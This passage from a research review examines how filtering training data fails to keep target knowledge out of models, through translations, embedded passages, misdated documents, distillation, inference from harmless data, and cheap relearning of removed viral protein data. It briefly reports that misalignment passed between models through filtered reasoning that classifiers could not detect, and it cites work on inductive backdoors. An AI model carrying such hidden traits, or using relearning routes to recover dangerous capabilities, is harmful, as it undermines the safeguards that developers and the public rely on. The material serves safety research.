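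Radford and colleagues did not train a second model without the 10 MB, so they did not prove that the ability came from it, although it is hard to see where else GPT-2 could have learned French vocabulary. They attribute the higher score for translating into English to the model's strong command of English. If a model recognizes a few words of a French sentence, its knowledge of English can help it guess the rest. Similarly, a few leaked facts from the target knowledge may help a model more if it already knows the surrounding science.

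Like GPT-2's training data, other English corpora contain some non-English text. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier over individual lines of six English corpora and found between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens in each. One of the six was C4, a web corpus whose makers had already used a classifier to remove non-English text. Such text made up 0.78% of the training data for the language model RoBERTa and 0.22% for T5.

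Blevins and Zettlemoyer also tested the models on labeling parts of speech in about 50 languages. RoBERTa tended to do better in languages that were more common in its training data, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for the smaller version and 0.67 for the larger one. The correlation for T5 was only 0.13, which they attribute partly to T5 replacing many unfamiliar characters with a placeholder. To check the classifier, they read 200 lines from each corpus that it had flagged as non-English, and in one corpus of stories more than a quarter of these were English. They didn't read any unflagged lines, so the check doesn't show how much foreign text the classifier missed.

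#### Removing the bilingual text

Correlations can't show that the leaked text caused the ability. A better test is to remove the text and train again. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) did this with smaller versions of Google's PaLM. PaLM's developers had included many languages on purpose, so its foreign text was not a filtering failure, but they had not deliberately added translations. The paper found that 1.4% of PaLM's training passages mixed English with another language, and that 0.34% contained at least one sentence along with its translation, for a total of more than 30 million such sentence pairs.

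Removing the detected translation pairs lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's scores for translation into English by an average of 7.4 BLEU for widely used languages. An 8-billion-parameter model lost only about 2 or 3 BLEU. The larger model may have learned to connect the languages from separate text in each one, or from translations that the detector missed. The detector could not find translations shorter than a sentence, so one like "parfum" would have stayed in the data.

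Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough version of this experiment in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 1.35-billion-parameter models from scratch on English and one other language (French, German or Spanish), with and without the documents that mixed the two languages. These documents made up about 2% of the corpus, and removing them cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU.

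The researchers then restored only the documents that contained translations, such as bilingual rental listings and thesis abstracts, and the score rose back to 20.2. These made up 14% of the mixed documents, or about 0.3% of the corpus. When the researchers instead restored documents that switched between languages without translating, which were five times as common, the score rose only to 12.4. So the amount of leaked material can be a poor guide to its effect, because a small share of the documents may account for most of what the model learns from it.

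Other abilities that involve two languages depended much less on the mixed documents. Without them, scores fell by 10% on average when models answered a question in one language about a passage in another. However, *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports that removing language-switching documents lowered the similarity between a model's internal representations of English and other languages from 0.66 to 0.43 on one measure. The two results are compatible because a model's internal representations can change a lot without much effect on its test scores.

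#### What this means for a safety filter

These experiments test the ability to translate. A developer filtering biology from training data worries instead that a model will learn a fact from a French paper and state it in English. Shao and colleagues' question-answering results suggest that models can connect languages without seeing translations, but those models were given the passage, so they did not have to remember anything.

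*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists filtering across languages as an unsolved problem. The Deep Ignorance models largely avoid it because their pretraining corpus is in English, but a rough calculation suggests that some target material in other languages remains. If 0.22% of the corpus is in other languages, as with T5, it contains 1.1 billion non-English tokens. The blocklist seems to have caught target documents amounting to about 1% of the corpus. If target material is equally common in the non-English text, about 10 million of those tokens are target material. Missing all of them would lower the filter's recall by only about 0.2 percentage points, but they would still amount to more text than all the French in GPT-2's training data.

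### Passages inside harmless documents

The French in GPT-2's training data got through filtering because it was inside documents about other things. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites this as evidence that models can learn from short passages, which a document filter can catch only by also removing a lot of harmless text around them. One of the paper's examples is an article about growing vegetables in water that briefly mentions *E. coli* and salmonella.

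A document-level score tends to dilute such passages. In a simplified example, a classifier scores each word in a 5,000-word gardening article and averages the scores. The article contains a 200-word target passage whose words each score 0.95, while all other words score 0.01.

| Text being scored | Words from the target passage | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article (5,000 words) | 200 | 0.05 |
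| 500-word chunk with the whole passage | 200 | 0.39 |
| 250-word chunk with the whole passage | 200 | 0.76 |
| 250-word chunk with half the passage | 100 | 0.39 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps the article when scoring the whole text or 500-word chunks. When scoring 250-word chunks, it removes the article if the passage falls inside one chunk, but keeps it if a boundary splits the passage in half. Overlapping chunks solve this. If a new 250-word chunk starts every 125 words, at least one chunk will contain 162 or more words of the passage and score at least 0.62.

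Real classifiers do more than average over words, and a good one may detect a short passage in a long text. But developers often train classifiers on labels for whole documents, most of which are about one subject, so the training includes few examples of a target passage inside a document about something else.

Chunking increases false alarms because each chunk gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one harmless chunk in a thousand, it will flag about 2% of harmless documents that have 20 chunks. Even when the classifier is right, removing the whole gardening article also removes 4,800 harmless words. The main attraction of token-level filtering is that deleting only the flagged words would avoid most of that loss.

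In the Deep Ignorance pipeline, chunking helps only with documents that the blocklist has already flagged. A long article with a short target passage may contain one blocklist term or none, which is too few for the classifier to score its chunks. To catch more embedded passages, a developer could also send documents with a single term to the classifier, or run the classifier on everything.

Shao and colleagues' method for finding mixed-language documents shows how a cheap first stage can be made sensitive to short passages. They classified each sentence by language and calculated each language's share *P* of the document, weighting sentences by length. They then calculated the entropy of the two shares,

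*H* = −Σ *P* log *P*,

which is zero if the document is all in one language and highest if it is evenly split. Any document with an entropy above 0.1 went to a second stage, where Llama 3.3 70B checked it. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.1 corresponds to about 2% of the text being in the second language, or 20 words in a 1,000-word page. The first stage flagged 5% of the corpus and the second confirmed about 2%, so more than half of the flags were false alarms, which is a reasonable price for a first stage.

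### Documents with the wrong date

Some developers filter by date instead of subject. They train models only on text from before a certain year, so that historians and forecasters can query a model without information about later events. These models are useful for studying leaks because later facts are often hard to infer from earlier text. A model trained on text from before 1931 might predict another war in Europe, but it could hardly predict the name of a law passed in 1933.

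Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They say later material can get in when a modern document has the wrong date in its catalog record, or when an old book includes a modern introduction or footnotes. The second is another case of a passage inside a harmless document, because the book's date is correct and most of its text is old.

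The researchers tried to catch both with a classifier that looked for anachronistic phrases in each document, but this was not enough. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws, with some of the dates wrong. (The text attributes this knowledge to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version, but a caption attributes it to the 13-billion-parameter one.) The larger model has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

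In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced some leaks to particular publications. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text dated between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it from Harvard Library's digitized books. They removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions. Yet the model had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

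The cause was how library catalogs date publications. The main date for an ordinary book is the year of printing, but for a journal or other series it may be the year the series began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a later volume describing the new republic passed the filter. The leak about the Civil Rights Act probably came from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. Checking a sample of catalog dates against the cutoff would not have revealed either leak. The researchers could not find the source of a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

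Luo and colleagues also asked several of these models about 1,744 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how often they gave correct information that wasn't in the question.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 287,860 examples | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie, before instruction tuning | 1930 | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, after instruction tuning | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
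| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The leakage rates are low, but they need to be read with the column before them. TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect record means very little, because this small model also gets almost nothing right about events before its cutoff. Some of the correct answers about later events may also be lucky guesses. If the answer must also give the right year, TypewriterLM's rate falls to 0.1%, or about one event, and talkie's falls to zero. But talkie's makers had already noticed knowledge of the postwar world in the model, so a zero on this test does not show that nothing leaked.

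The tools that prepare a corpus can also add target material. Old books have to be converted from images to text, and Levine and colleagues found that conversion systems based on modern vision-language models sometimes insert modern facts. A filter that runs before the conversion or relies on the date of the original book will miss these additions.

### Later training stages

After pretraining, developers train most models further on examples of instructions and answers, on pairs of better and worse responses, and on problems with automatically checked solutions. Target material can enter through the data for any of these stages, even if the developer filtered the pretraining corpus carefully.

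Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of MBPP problems in every stage of Olmo 3's training data that they examined. In the reinforcement learning data, they also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the problems in ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test. Olmo's developers had reported the model's score on that test and have since corrected the error. Ordinary string matching would have caught these copies.

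O'Brien and colleagues also filtered their annealing data and did no formal instruction tuning, which rules out most leakage by this route. But they may have let some target material back in when they topped up the weak-filter model's annealing data with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. These documents were more likely than most to contain target material that the classifier had missed.

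The makers of historical models have thought about the later stages of training more than most, because nearly all instruction data is modern. Levine and colleagues wrote talkie's first instruction examples using old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but they later used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this affected its behavior, and report that the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles after reinforcement learning.

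It is less clear that these conversations taught talkie modern facts. In Luo and colleagues' results, instruction tuning raised its score on events after the cutoff from 0.3% to 0.9%, but raised its score on earlier events from 8.8% to 53.3%. If tuning had mainly added modern facts, the score on later events should have risen proportionally more. It seems more likely that tuning made the model better at answering questions and so revealed leaks that were already there. An untuned reference model may therefore appear more ignorant in tests than it is.

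For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues adopted a stricter rule. They took each answer in the instruction data from a pre-1913 document and rejected any answer containing a word that was neither in that document nor on a short list of common function words. If a developer applied the same rule to documents that had passed a subject filter, the answers would add no new technical vocabulary. The rule does not cover questions, so people had to check those that Claude Opus wrote for the smaller of the two instruction sets for modern knowledge.

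Synthetic text and distillation raise a similar problem. In distillation, a new model learns to imitate an existing one, called the teacher. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that synthetic data and distilled examples can preserve the content of test questions after developers have deleted the questions themselves. The paper does not measure this effect, but the mechanism is straightforward. A teacher that has learned the target material may include it in the text it generates, sometimes in response to a prompt about something else.

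If the student learns from generated text, the developer can at least filter that text. Some forms of distillation train the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Suppose the training text says "The capital of Australia is a planned city." After "is", a well-informed teacher will give some probability to "Canberra", and the student will learn to do the same, even though the name never appears in the text. A filter applied only to the text cannot detect this. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem in their Korean experiment because their teacher had been trained only on English.

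## What a model can infer from material no filter would remove

Even a filter with perfect recall can't guarantee an ignorant model, because a model can work out some facts it never read. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the harmless example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A developer could delete every document that answers this question directly, but the model could still learn from one page that Swift was born in 1989 and from another that Camilo José Cela won the 1989 prize, and no sensible filter would remove either page.

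Evans calls this out-of-context reasoning. The model reaches a conclusion that takes reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't appear in its prompt or in the text it writes. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that language models can make such inferences from facts in their earlier training data. Models can also generalize from permitted material to similar things that the filter removed. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that filters approve.

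### An unnamed city identified from distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained models on documents that depended on a hidden fact but never stated it. They then asked questions that a model could answer reliably only if it had inferred the fact.

One experiment hid the identities of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) behind random code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. Each training example gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one, for instance that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. The researchers paired each coded city with 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away so that a close neighbor would not reveal the answer, and added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance. This produced about 5,000 examples per coded city, counting different phrasings, and the researchers trained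 GPT-3.5 on each example once.

Distances from three known cities usually determine a point on the globe, so the examples together identify Paris, although no single example does. A filter for documents that identify City 50337 as Paris would have removed nothing.

The researchers then asked about the coded cities without putting any distances in the prompt or letting the model reason in writing. Across ten training runs, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. They also asked which of five foods is common in each city, taking the wrong options from neighboring countries. The models gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for blind guessing. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, it did no better than the baseline. The trained models had therefore probably worked out the cities during training, rather than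 by recalling and comparing distances as they answered.

Another experiment used biased coins, with only one flip in each document. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time with 90% accuracy. Models trained on the 80% coin gave a higher probability to "80%" than models trained on the 70% coin. This difference let the researchers identify which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on. However, all the models leaned towards 80% when asked directly, so their answers did not reliably show what they had learned.

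GPT-3.5 also failed when the hidden city was Ankara, concluding that it was Istanbul even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers therefore chose five very well-known cities, so the 56% figure comes from favorable cases. They also told the model in a standing instruction that the codes stood for real cities, which is a large hint. After training on the inputs and outputs of mathematical functions, GPT-3.5 could write down most of the simple functions but struggled with those that combined multiplication and addition. It did poorly, though still better than chance, when the examples came from an unlabeled mixture of two functions.

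Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make inferences like these in safety-relevant settings, which would require much more complex reasoning. Hints are also harder to use in ordinary training data than in thousands of examples about five cities, because they are mixed with much irrelevant text.

### Do larger models infer more?

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. On three of these, the two models were about equally good at the training task, so GPT-4's advantage was in inferring and using the hidden fact.

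These commercial models may differ in more than size. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) varied size directly, in small models trained on artificial tasks. Larger models were consistently better at compositional reasoning (combining known relations). Analogical reasoning (carrying a pattern from one set of items to another) was less predictable. The narrowest models almost never learned it, models of middling width often did, and the widest had more difficulty. Task complexity also affected performance in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), which taught models relations such as a < b and b < c and tested them on a < c.

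Scale therefore seems to help, at least with combining facts, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. But these results may not carry over to a reference model, which should have no existing knowledge of the target for hints to connect to. GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris, and the distances only had to connect a new label to that knowledge. Similarly, in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), the model already knew about the historical figure whose persona it adopted after training on 90 harmless biographical details that did not uniquely identify anyone. The function experiments are a closer match, since GPT-3.5 could also learn uncommon functions such as x + 883, but these are far simpler than a laboratory method.

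A model can pick up a trait from training data that contains no hints a reader could recognize. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that a model trained on a misaligned model's written reasoning became misaligned, even though the researchers had kept only correct and aligned examples. Classifiers could not reliably detect the trait in the text. This result concerns a behavioral trait and doesn't show that a model can pick up facts in the same way.

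### Unsafe pictures from a filtered pool

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter image generator from scratch, as a reference model must be trained. The training data was about 8 million captioned pictures, all made by other image generators. A classifier called LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of the pictures as unsafe, for content such as violence or nudity. The researchers trained versions with different shares of flagged pictures and gave each one 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were designed to elicit unsafe pictures.

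| Flagged share of training pictures | Unsafe share of outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Removing every flagged picture left about four fifths of the unsafe output. To check whether unsafe pictures that LlavaGuard had missed could explain this, the researchers ran three other classifiers on the 7.85 million pictures it had passed. At least two of the three flagged 1.0% of them. The researchers then removed every picture that any of the four classifiers had flagged, which cut the pool by another 14.7%, and trained a new model. Its unsafe output was still 13.6%. A model trained on 1.5 million real web images that had passed LlavaGuard produced even more, 23.1%.

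Friedrich and colleagues conclude that pictures the filter missed cannot explain the remainder, and that the model can probably compose unsafe pictures from individually safe ones. For example, a model that can draw a kitchen knife and an angry man can combine them into a threatening scene.

They are probably right that leakage is not the main cause, but comparing 1.0% missed pictures with a 13–23% output rate may understate its importance. In their results, restoring 1.2% of unsafe pictures raised unsafe output by about 4 points. If the missed pictures have a similar effect, 1.0% would account for about 3 points, or perhaps more, since the first few unsafe pictures seem to matter most. The stricter filter did lower the output by 3 points, which fits this estimate but is only about a fifth of the 16.6% output rate.

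The 3-point drop is uncertain. When the researchers trained the 0% model with five different random seeds, the average unsafe rate ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, though two seeds gave nearly identical results in a separate replication. With pools of 769,000 pictures each, the stricter filter lowered the rate by only 1.5 points. All four classifiers may also miss the same kinds of pictures, in which case the stricter pool still contains some leaked material.

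The researchers ran the 1.0% check on the generated pictures, so it doesn't apply to the 23.1% result. On the web images, requiring all four classifiers to agree would have reduced the share kept from 99.1% to 93.9%. They did not train a model on this stricter pool, so it isn't clear how much of the 23.1% came from missed images.

Ruling out leakage as the main cause does not establish composition, since at least two other explanations remain:

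- **Pretrained components.** The model read its prompts through a text encoder that other developers had trained on data this filter never touched. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to avoid unsafe content, lowered the 0% model's unsafe output from 16.6% to 9.6%. Pretrained vision networks also guided the image model's training, and they may have passed on some knowledge of unsafe content.
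- **Errors in judging the outputs.** The four classifiers put the 0% model's unsafe output anywhere from 9.2% to 19.3%. LlavaGuard also gave higher rates to half-trained models, about 30% after a quarter of the training, which suggests that it flags some pictures because they are malformed.

Composition probably accounts for some of the rest. Restoring the flagged pictures raised the share of outputs with nudity from 2.7% to 4.5%, but had almost no effect on hateful scenes or disasters. A model may need training images of nudity to draw it well, but it can assemble a hateful scene from ordinary parts. Friedrich and colleagues suggest the text encoder as another reason.

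The same distinction applies to text. A model can learn skills, and facts that follow a regular pattern, from permitted material more easily than it can learn arbitrary details such as a phone number or the name of a law.

### Protein models trained without viruses

It is easier to know what a filter removed from protein data than from text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden parts of the chain, much as a text model learns to predict words. Databases record which organism each protein comes from, so a developer can remove everything labeled as viral without interpreting any text.

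Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, did this with a database of about 50 million proteins. They used four filters, each removing everything the narrower ones did and more.

| Filter | What it removed | Proteins removed | Share of database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | Families of viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
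| Tier 2 | Families that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 1 | All proteins labeled as viral | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | All of these and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Viruses and their hosts have exchanged genes, so some proteins labeled as animal or bacterial resemble viral ones. Tier 0 removed any protein that matched a viral one in at least 30% of its amino acids over most of its length.

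The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. They measured how well each model predicted hidden amino acids in viral proteins that none of the models had trained on. The score is cross-entropy loss, which is higher when predictions are worse. The last column below shows the relatives' share of the total loss that filtering added.

| Parameters | Loss added by removing labeled viral proteins | Further loss added by removing relatives | Relatives' share |
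|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 (not significant) | – |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 (not significant) | – |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | 14% |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | 22% |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | 33% |

The relatives made no measurable difference to the smallest models, but the larger ones apparently learned a good deal about viral proteins from them. A developer who tested the tier 1 filter only on small models would have concluded that the relatives were harmless to keep. Whether the relatives count as leaked material depends on how the developer defines the target. They contain much of the same information as viral proteins but are not labeled as viral.

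The models also predicted how mutations would affect a protein, and the researchers scored these predictions by rank correlation with laboratory measurements (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance). From the smallest model size to the largest, the unfiltered model's average correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The tier 1 model's rose by 0.071, or 36% as much, although its training data contained no labeled viral proteins. On other proteins, the tier 1 model's correlation rose 99% as much as the unfiltered model's.

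The 36% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%, and it comes from one training run per model. Tier 1 also kept the relatives, which may account for part of the gain. Still, as the filtered model grew, it got better at a task involving viral proteins while falling further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, so a growing gap does not mean that the filtered model is getting worse. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies of language models that also found larger gaps in larger models, one with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and the other with models of up to 5 billion.

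A small gap between the filtered and unfiltered models can also be misleading. Retroviruses accounted for about half of the 3-billion-parameter model's loss of accuracy on mutations, and some other families showed almost no loss. The filtered model might have inferred what it needed about those families, or the unfiltered model might have learned little about them. In the test with hidden amino acids, the larger models tended to lose most on the families that the unfiltered model predicted best.

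Other results in the paper suggest that inference has limits. Removing only some viral families from the training data of the 650-million-parameter model hardly changed its predictions for the remaining families. The model seems to have learned each family mainly from that family's own proteins. But further training on permitted data did help with mutations. Training the largest tier 0 model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its average correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model, and 33% of the gap on a separate set of tests. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

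#### The cost of relearning

Training the filtered models on the removed viral proteins restored their average performance. The largest model needed at most 24 exaFLOPs (24 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), which Maiwald and colleagues price at under $80. The 650-million-parameter model needed less than 5 exaFLOPs. Larger models learned faster per training step but had more performance to recover.

The largest model needed at most 1.3 billion tokens, about 0.4% of its pretraining total. It had never trained on a labeled viral protein before this, so quick recovery alone does not show that a model had hidden knowledge.

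The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, also filtered their training data, leaving out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Black and colleagues showed in 2025 that training the model further on the missing genomes improved some of the capabilities the filter was supposed to limit. But Maiwald and colleagues point out that there is no unfiltered Evo 2, so nobody knows how the model would have performed without the filter. Casper and colleagues cite BioRiskEval, a 2025 evaluation by Wei and colleagues, as evidence that filtering out a niche scientific topic does not provide a lasting safeguard. Weak protection could result from leaked material, inference or relearning with little further training, and each calls for a different response.

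### Does the residue shrink as recall rises?

To tell leakage from inference, a developer can train several models using filters with different recall and see what happens to the residual capability. If *L* is the amount of leaked material, the residual capability is roughly

*R*(*L*) = *R*₀ + *f*(*L*),

where *f*(*L*) is the part due to leakage, which is zero when nothing leaks, and *R*₀ is what would remain with perfect recall. *R*₀ includes inference, but also anything else that raises the score, such as good guessing on multiple-choice questions.

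In the following invented example, the corpus contains 100,000 target documents and chance level is 25%.

| Recall | Documents leaked | Score if leakage explains everything | Score if *R*₀ is 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20,000 | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 10,000 | 29% | 32% |
| 95% | 5,000 | 27% | 31.5% |
| 98% | 2,000 | 25.8% | 31.2% |

The score at 80% recall is the same in both cases, so one filtered model isn't enough to tell them apart. By 98% recall, the scores clearly differ. If leakage is the only cause, a better filter will solve the problem. If *R*₀ is 6 points, even a perfect filter would leave the score at 31%, and the developer would have to either remove some of the related material too or accept a reference model that isn't fully knowledge-free.

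The example assumes that each leaked document adds the same amount to the score. In the image experiment, the effect leveled off. Reducing the flagged share from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by only 0.9 points, which could easily look like a floor at about 25%. Removing the rest lowered it by another 8.9 points. A developer who compares two leaky filters may mistake leakage for inference, so at least one filter needs very high recall.

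A stricter filter usually also removes more harmless material, including hints from which a model might infer the target knowledge. The residue can therefore shrink even if nothing had leaked. Tier 0, for example, removed 1.9 million proteins that were not labeled as viral. One control is to remove an equal amount of related but harmless material while leaving recall unchanged. Another is to start from the strictest filter and add back known amounts of target material, which changes *L* and almost nothing else. The developer can then extrapolate the curve towards *L* = 0, using an audit of the documents that passed the filter to estimate how much target material remained before any was added back.

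Differences between training runs limit how small an effect this test can detect. The five 0% image models had a standard deviation of about 2 points. With that much variation, a developer would need about 14 models of each kind for a 1.5-point difference to equal two standard errors. It takes less compute to put back enough target material to produce a much larger difference, and to do most of the runs on small models. But the protein results show a risk in relying on small models alone, since the effect of the relatives only appeared at 150 million parameters.

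## How much leaked material teaches a model

An audit can estimate how many target documents a filter missed, but not how much a model will learn from them. Researchers can measure this by leaving a known amount of target material in the training data and testing what the model learns. If learning is proportional to the amount left in, a filter with 99% recall prevents about 99% of the learning. If a small amount teaches the model most of the material, even 99% recall may be too low. If a model learns nothing until it has seen a fact many times, 95% could be enough. Researchers have found evidence for each pattern, depending on the kind of knowledge and how they measured it.

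### Spanish in a collection of English stories

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, ran this experiment with Spanish as the target knowledge. They had Claude 3 Haiku translate all of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in English, into Spanish, which gave them 466 million English tokens and 718 million Spanish ones. They then trained 64-million-parameter models on the English and a chosen share of the Spanish, as if a filter had missed that share. They measured each model's loss on new Spanish stories (a higher loss means worse predictions).

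The loss fell quickly as soon as any Spanish got through the filter. A 1% leak, about 7 million tokens, was enough to clearly distinguish a model from one that had seen no Spanish.

A language may be unusually easy to learn from a small leak, though. The same common words and grammatical rules recur in every story, so the first 1% of the Spanish probably contains much of what a model needs to predict the rest. Unrelated facts are different, because learning some of them helps very little with the others.

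Losses are hard to interpret, so Shilov and colleagues converted them into token counts. They trained a series of ordinary models on all the English plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and plotted each model's Spanish loss against the number of Spanish tokens it was trained on. A researcher can use this curve to estimate how many Spanish tokens would have produced the Spanish loss of another model of the same size.

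They built the curve to evaluate gradient masking, a training method that steers what a model learns about the target into a few parameters, which the developer then deletes. One masked model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish, 20% of the total. Its Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The researchers call the ratio of these two token counts "leakage", which here is 0.7%.

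Plain filtering always has a leakage of 1 on this scale. A model trained on filtered data is an ordinary model trained on whatever the filter missed, so the equivalent number of tokens equals the actual number by definition. A ratio of 1 means that filtering does nothing to weaken the material that gets through. It doesn't show that the model learned a lot.

A developer could build a similar curve for a real corpus by starting with the strictest filter available and adding back known amounts of target text. If a model trained with a less strict filter has the same loss on target text as a strict-filter model trained with 2 million tokens added back, the less strict filter let through the equivalent of 2 million more tokens than the strict one. This method can't detect target text that the strict filter missed, because every model on the curve trained on it. The estimate is also rough, because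 the added text is usually a random sample and real leaks are not. In the experiments on mixed-language documents, a small part of the leaked text accounted for most of its effect on the model.

### Biology outside the biology articles

Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from models with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They assigned each article to the topic that Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens. One filter removed only these articles, and another also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

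The researchers then calculated how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's loss.

| Test articles | Biology removed | Biology and related topics removed |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% less | 96% less |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% less | 67% less |
| General topics | 10% more | 15% more |

All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models spent more steps on general text and did better on general topics than the unfiltered one.

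A model trained on no articles labeled biology still predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the compute. Removing articles on related topics as well lowered this figure to 4%, which suggests that the model had learned some biology from them. Such leakage is hard to avoid when each article has only one label. If an article on malaria is labeled medicine, for example, its description of the parasite stays in the data. The model may also have inferred some biology from other facts in the related articles, and this experiment can't distinguish that from learning biology the articles stated directly.

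Removing the extra articles with the broader filter hardly changed the result for biology but did a lot of further damage to results on the related topics. Much of the remaining 4% probably isn't knowledge of biology, because predicting the next word in an article about frogs depends heavily on ordinary English, which all the models learned.

Loss can be misleading in other ways too. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters trained repeatedly on documents about particular entities. Its predictions of the text improved until they leveled off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. The paper also reports that the models barely learned facts about rarely mentioned entities.

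### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the experiment on removing medical knowledge, uses a similar measure called compute slowdown. Suppose a model trained on filtered data with 100 units of compute has a medical loss of 3.2, and an unfiltered model reaches the same loss with 10 units. The slowdown is then 10 times. By this measure, the two Wikipedia filters slowed the learning of biology by about 20 and 25 times.

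For models with 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford found a slowdown of about 30 times when they removed whole medical documents, and over 7,000 times when they removed individual medical tokens.

A slowdown of 30 times still leaves a model with a good deal of medical knowledge. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Dividing the compute by 30 therefore corresponds to dividing the parameters by about 5.5. By this measure, the document-filtered model was as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters.

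The same calculation for a factor of 7,000 gives an unfiltered model with about 21 million parameters. The smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the figure presumably comes from extending the trend beyond the measured range. The loss also somewhat favors token filtering, because it measures the prediction of medical tokens, which the method removes from training. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this advantage for one version of the method, so they also tested the models on questions. When the models answered health questions in their own words, token filtering again reduced correctness much more than document filtering did.

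The size of the difference suggests that the short medical passages a document filter leaves behind teach a model a great deal.

### Deliberately wrong labels

Even the best token classifier in that study had an error rate of about 11%. That rate counts both medical tokens the classifier missed and harmless tokens it flagged, so it is not the share of medical tokens that leaked. The researchers also measured errors against labels from an automated procedure, and some of those labels were wrong.

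To find out how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and trained new models, with up to 521 million parameters, on the resulting data. If the classifier's accuracy is *a* and the share of flipped labels is *r*, the new error rate is

1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*).

With *a* = 0.89, flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%, and flipping 10% raises it to about 19%.

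The compute slowdown fell as a power law in the error rate, so doubling the error rate from 1% to 2% divided the slowdown by the same factor as doubling it from 20% to 40%. The first few errors therefore do the most damage, much as the first few million tokens of Spanish mattered most.

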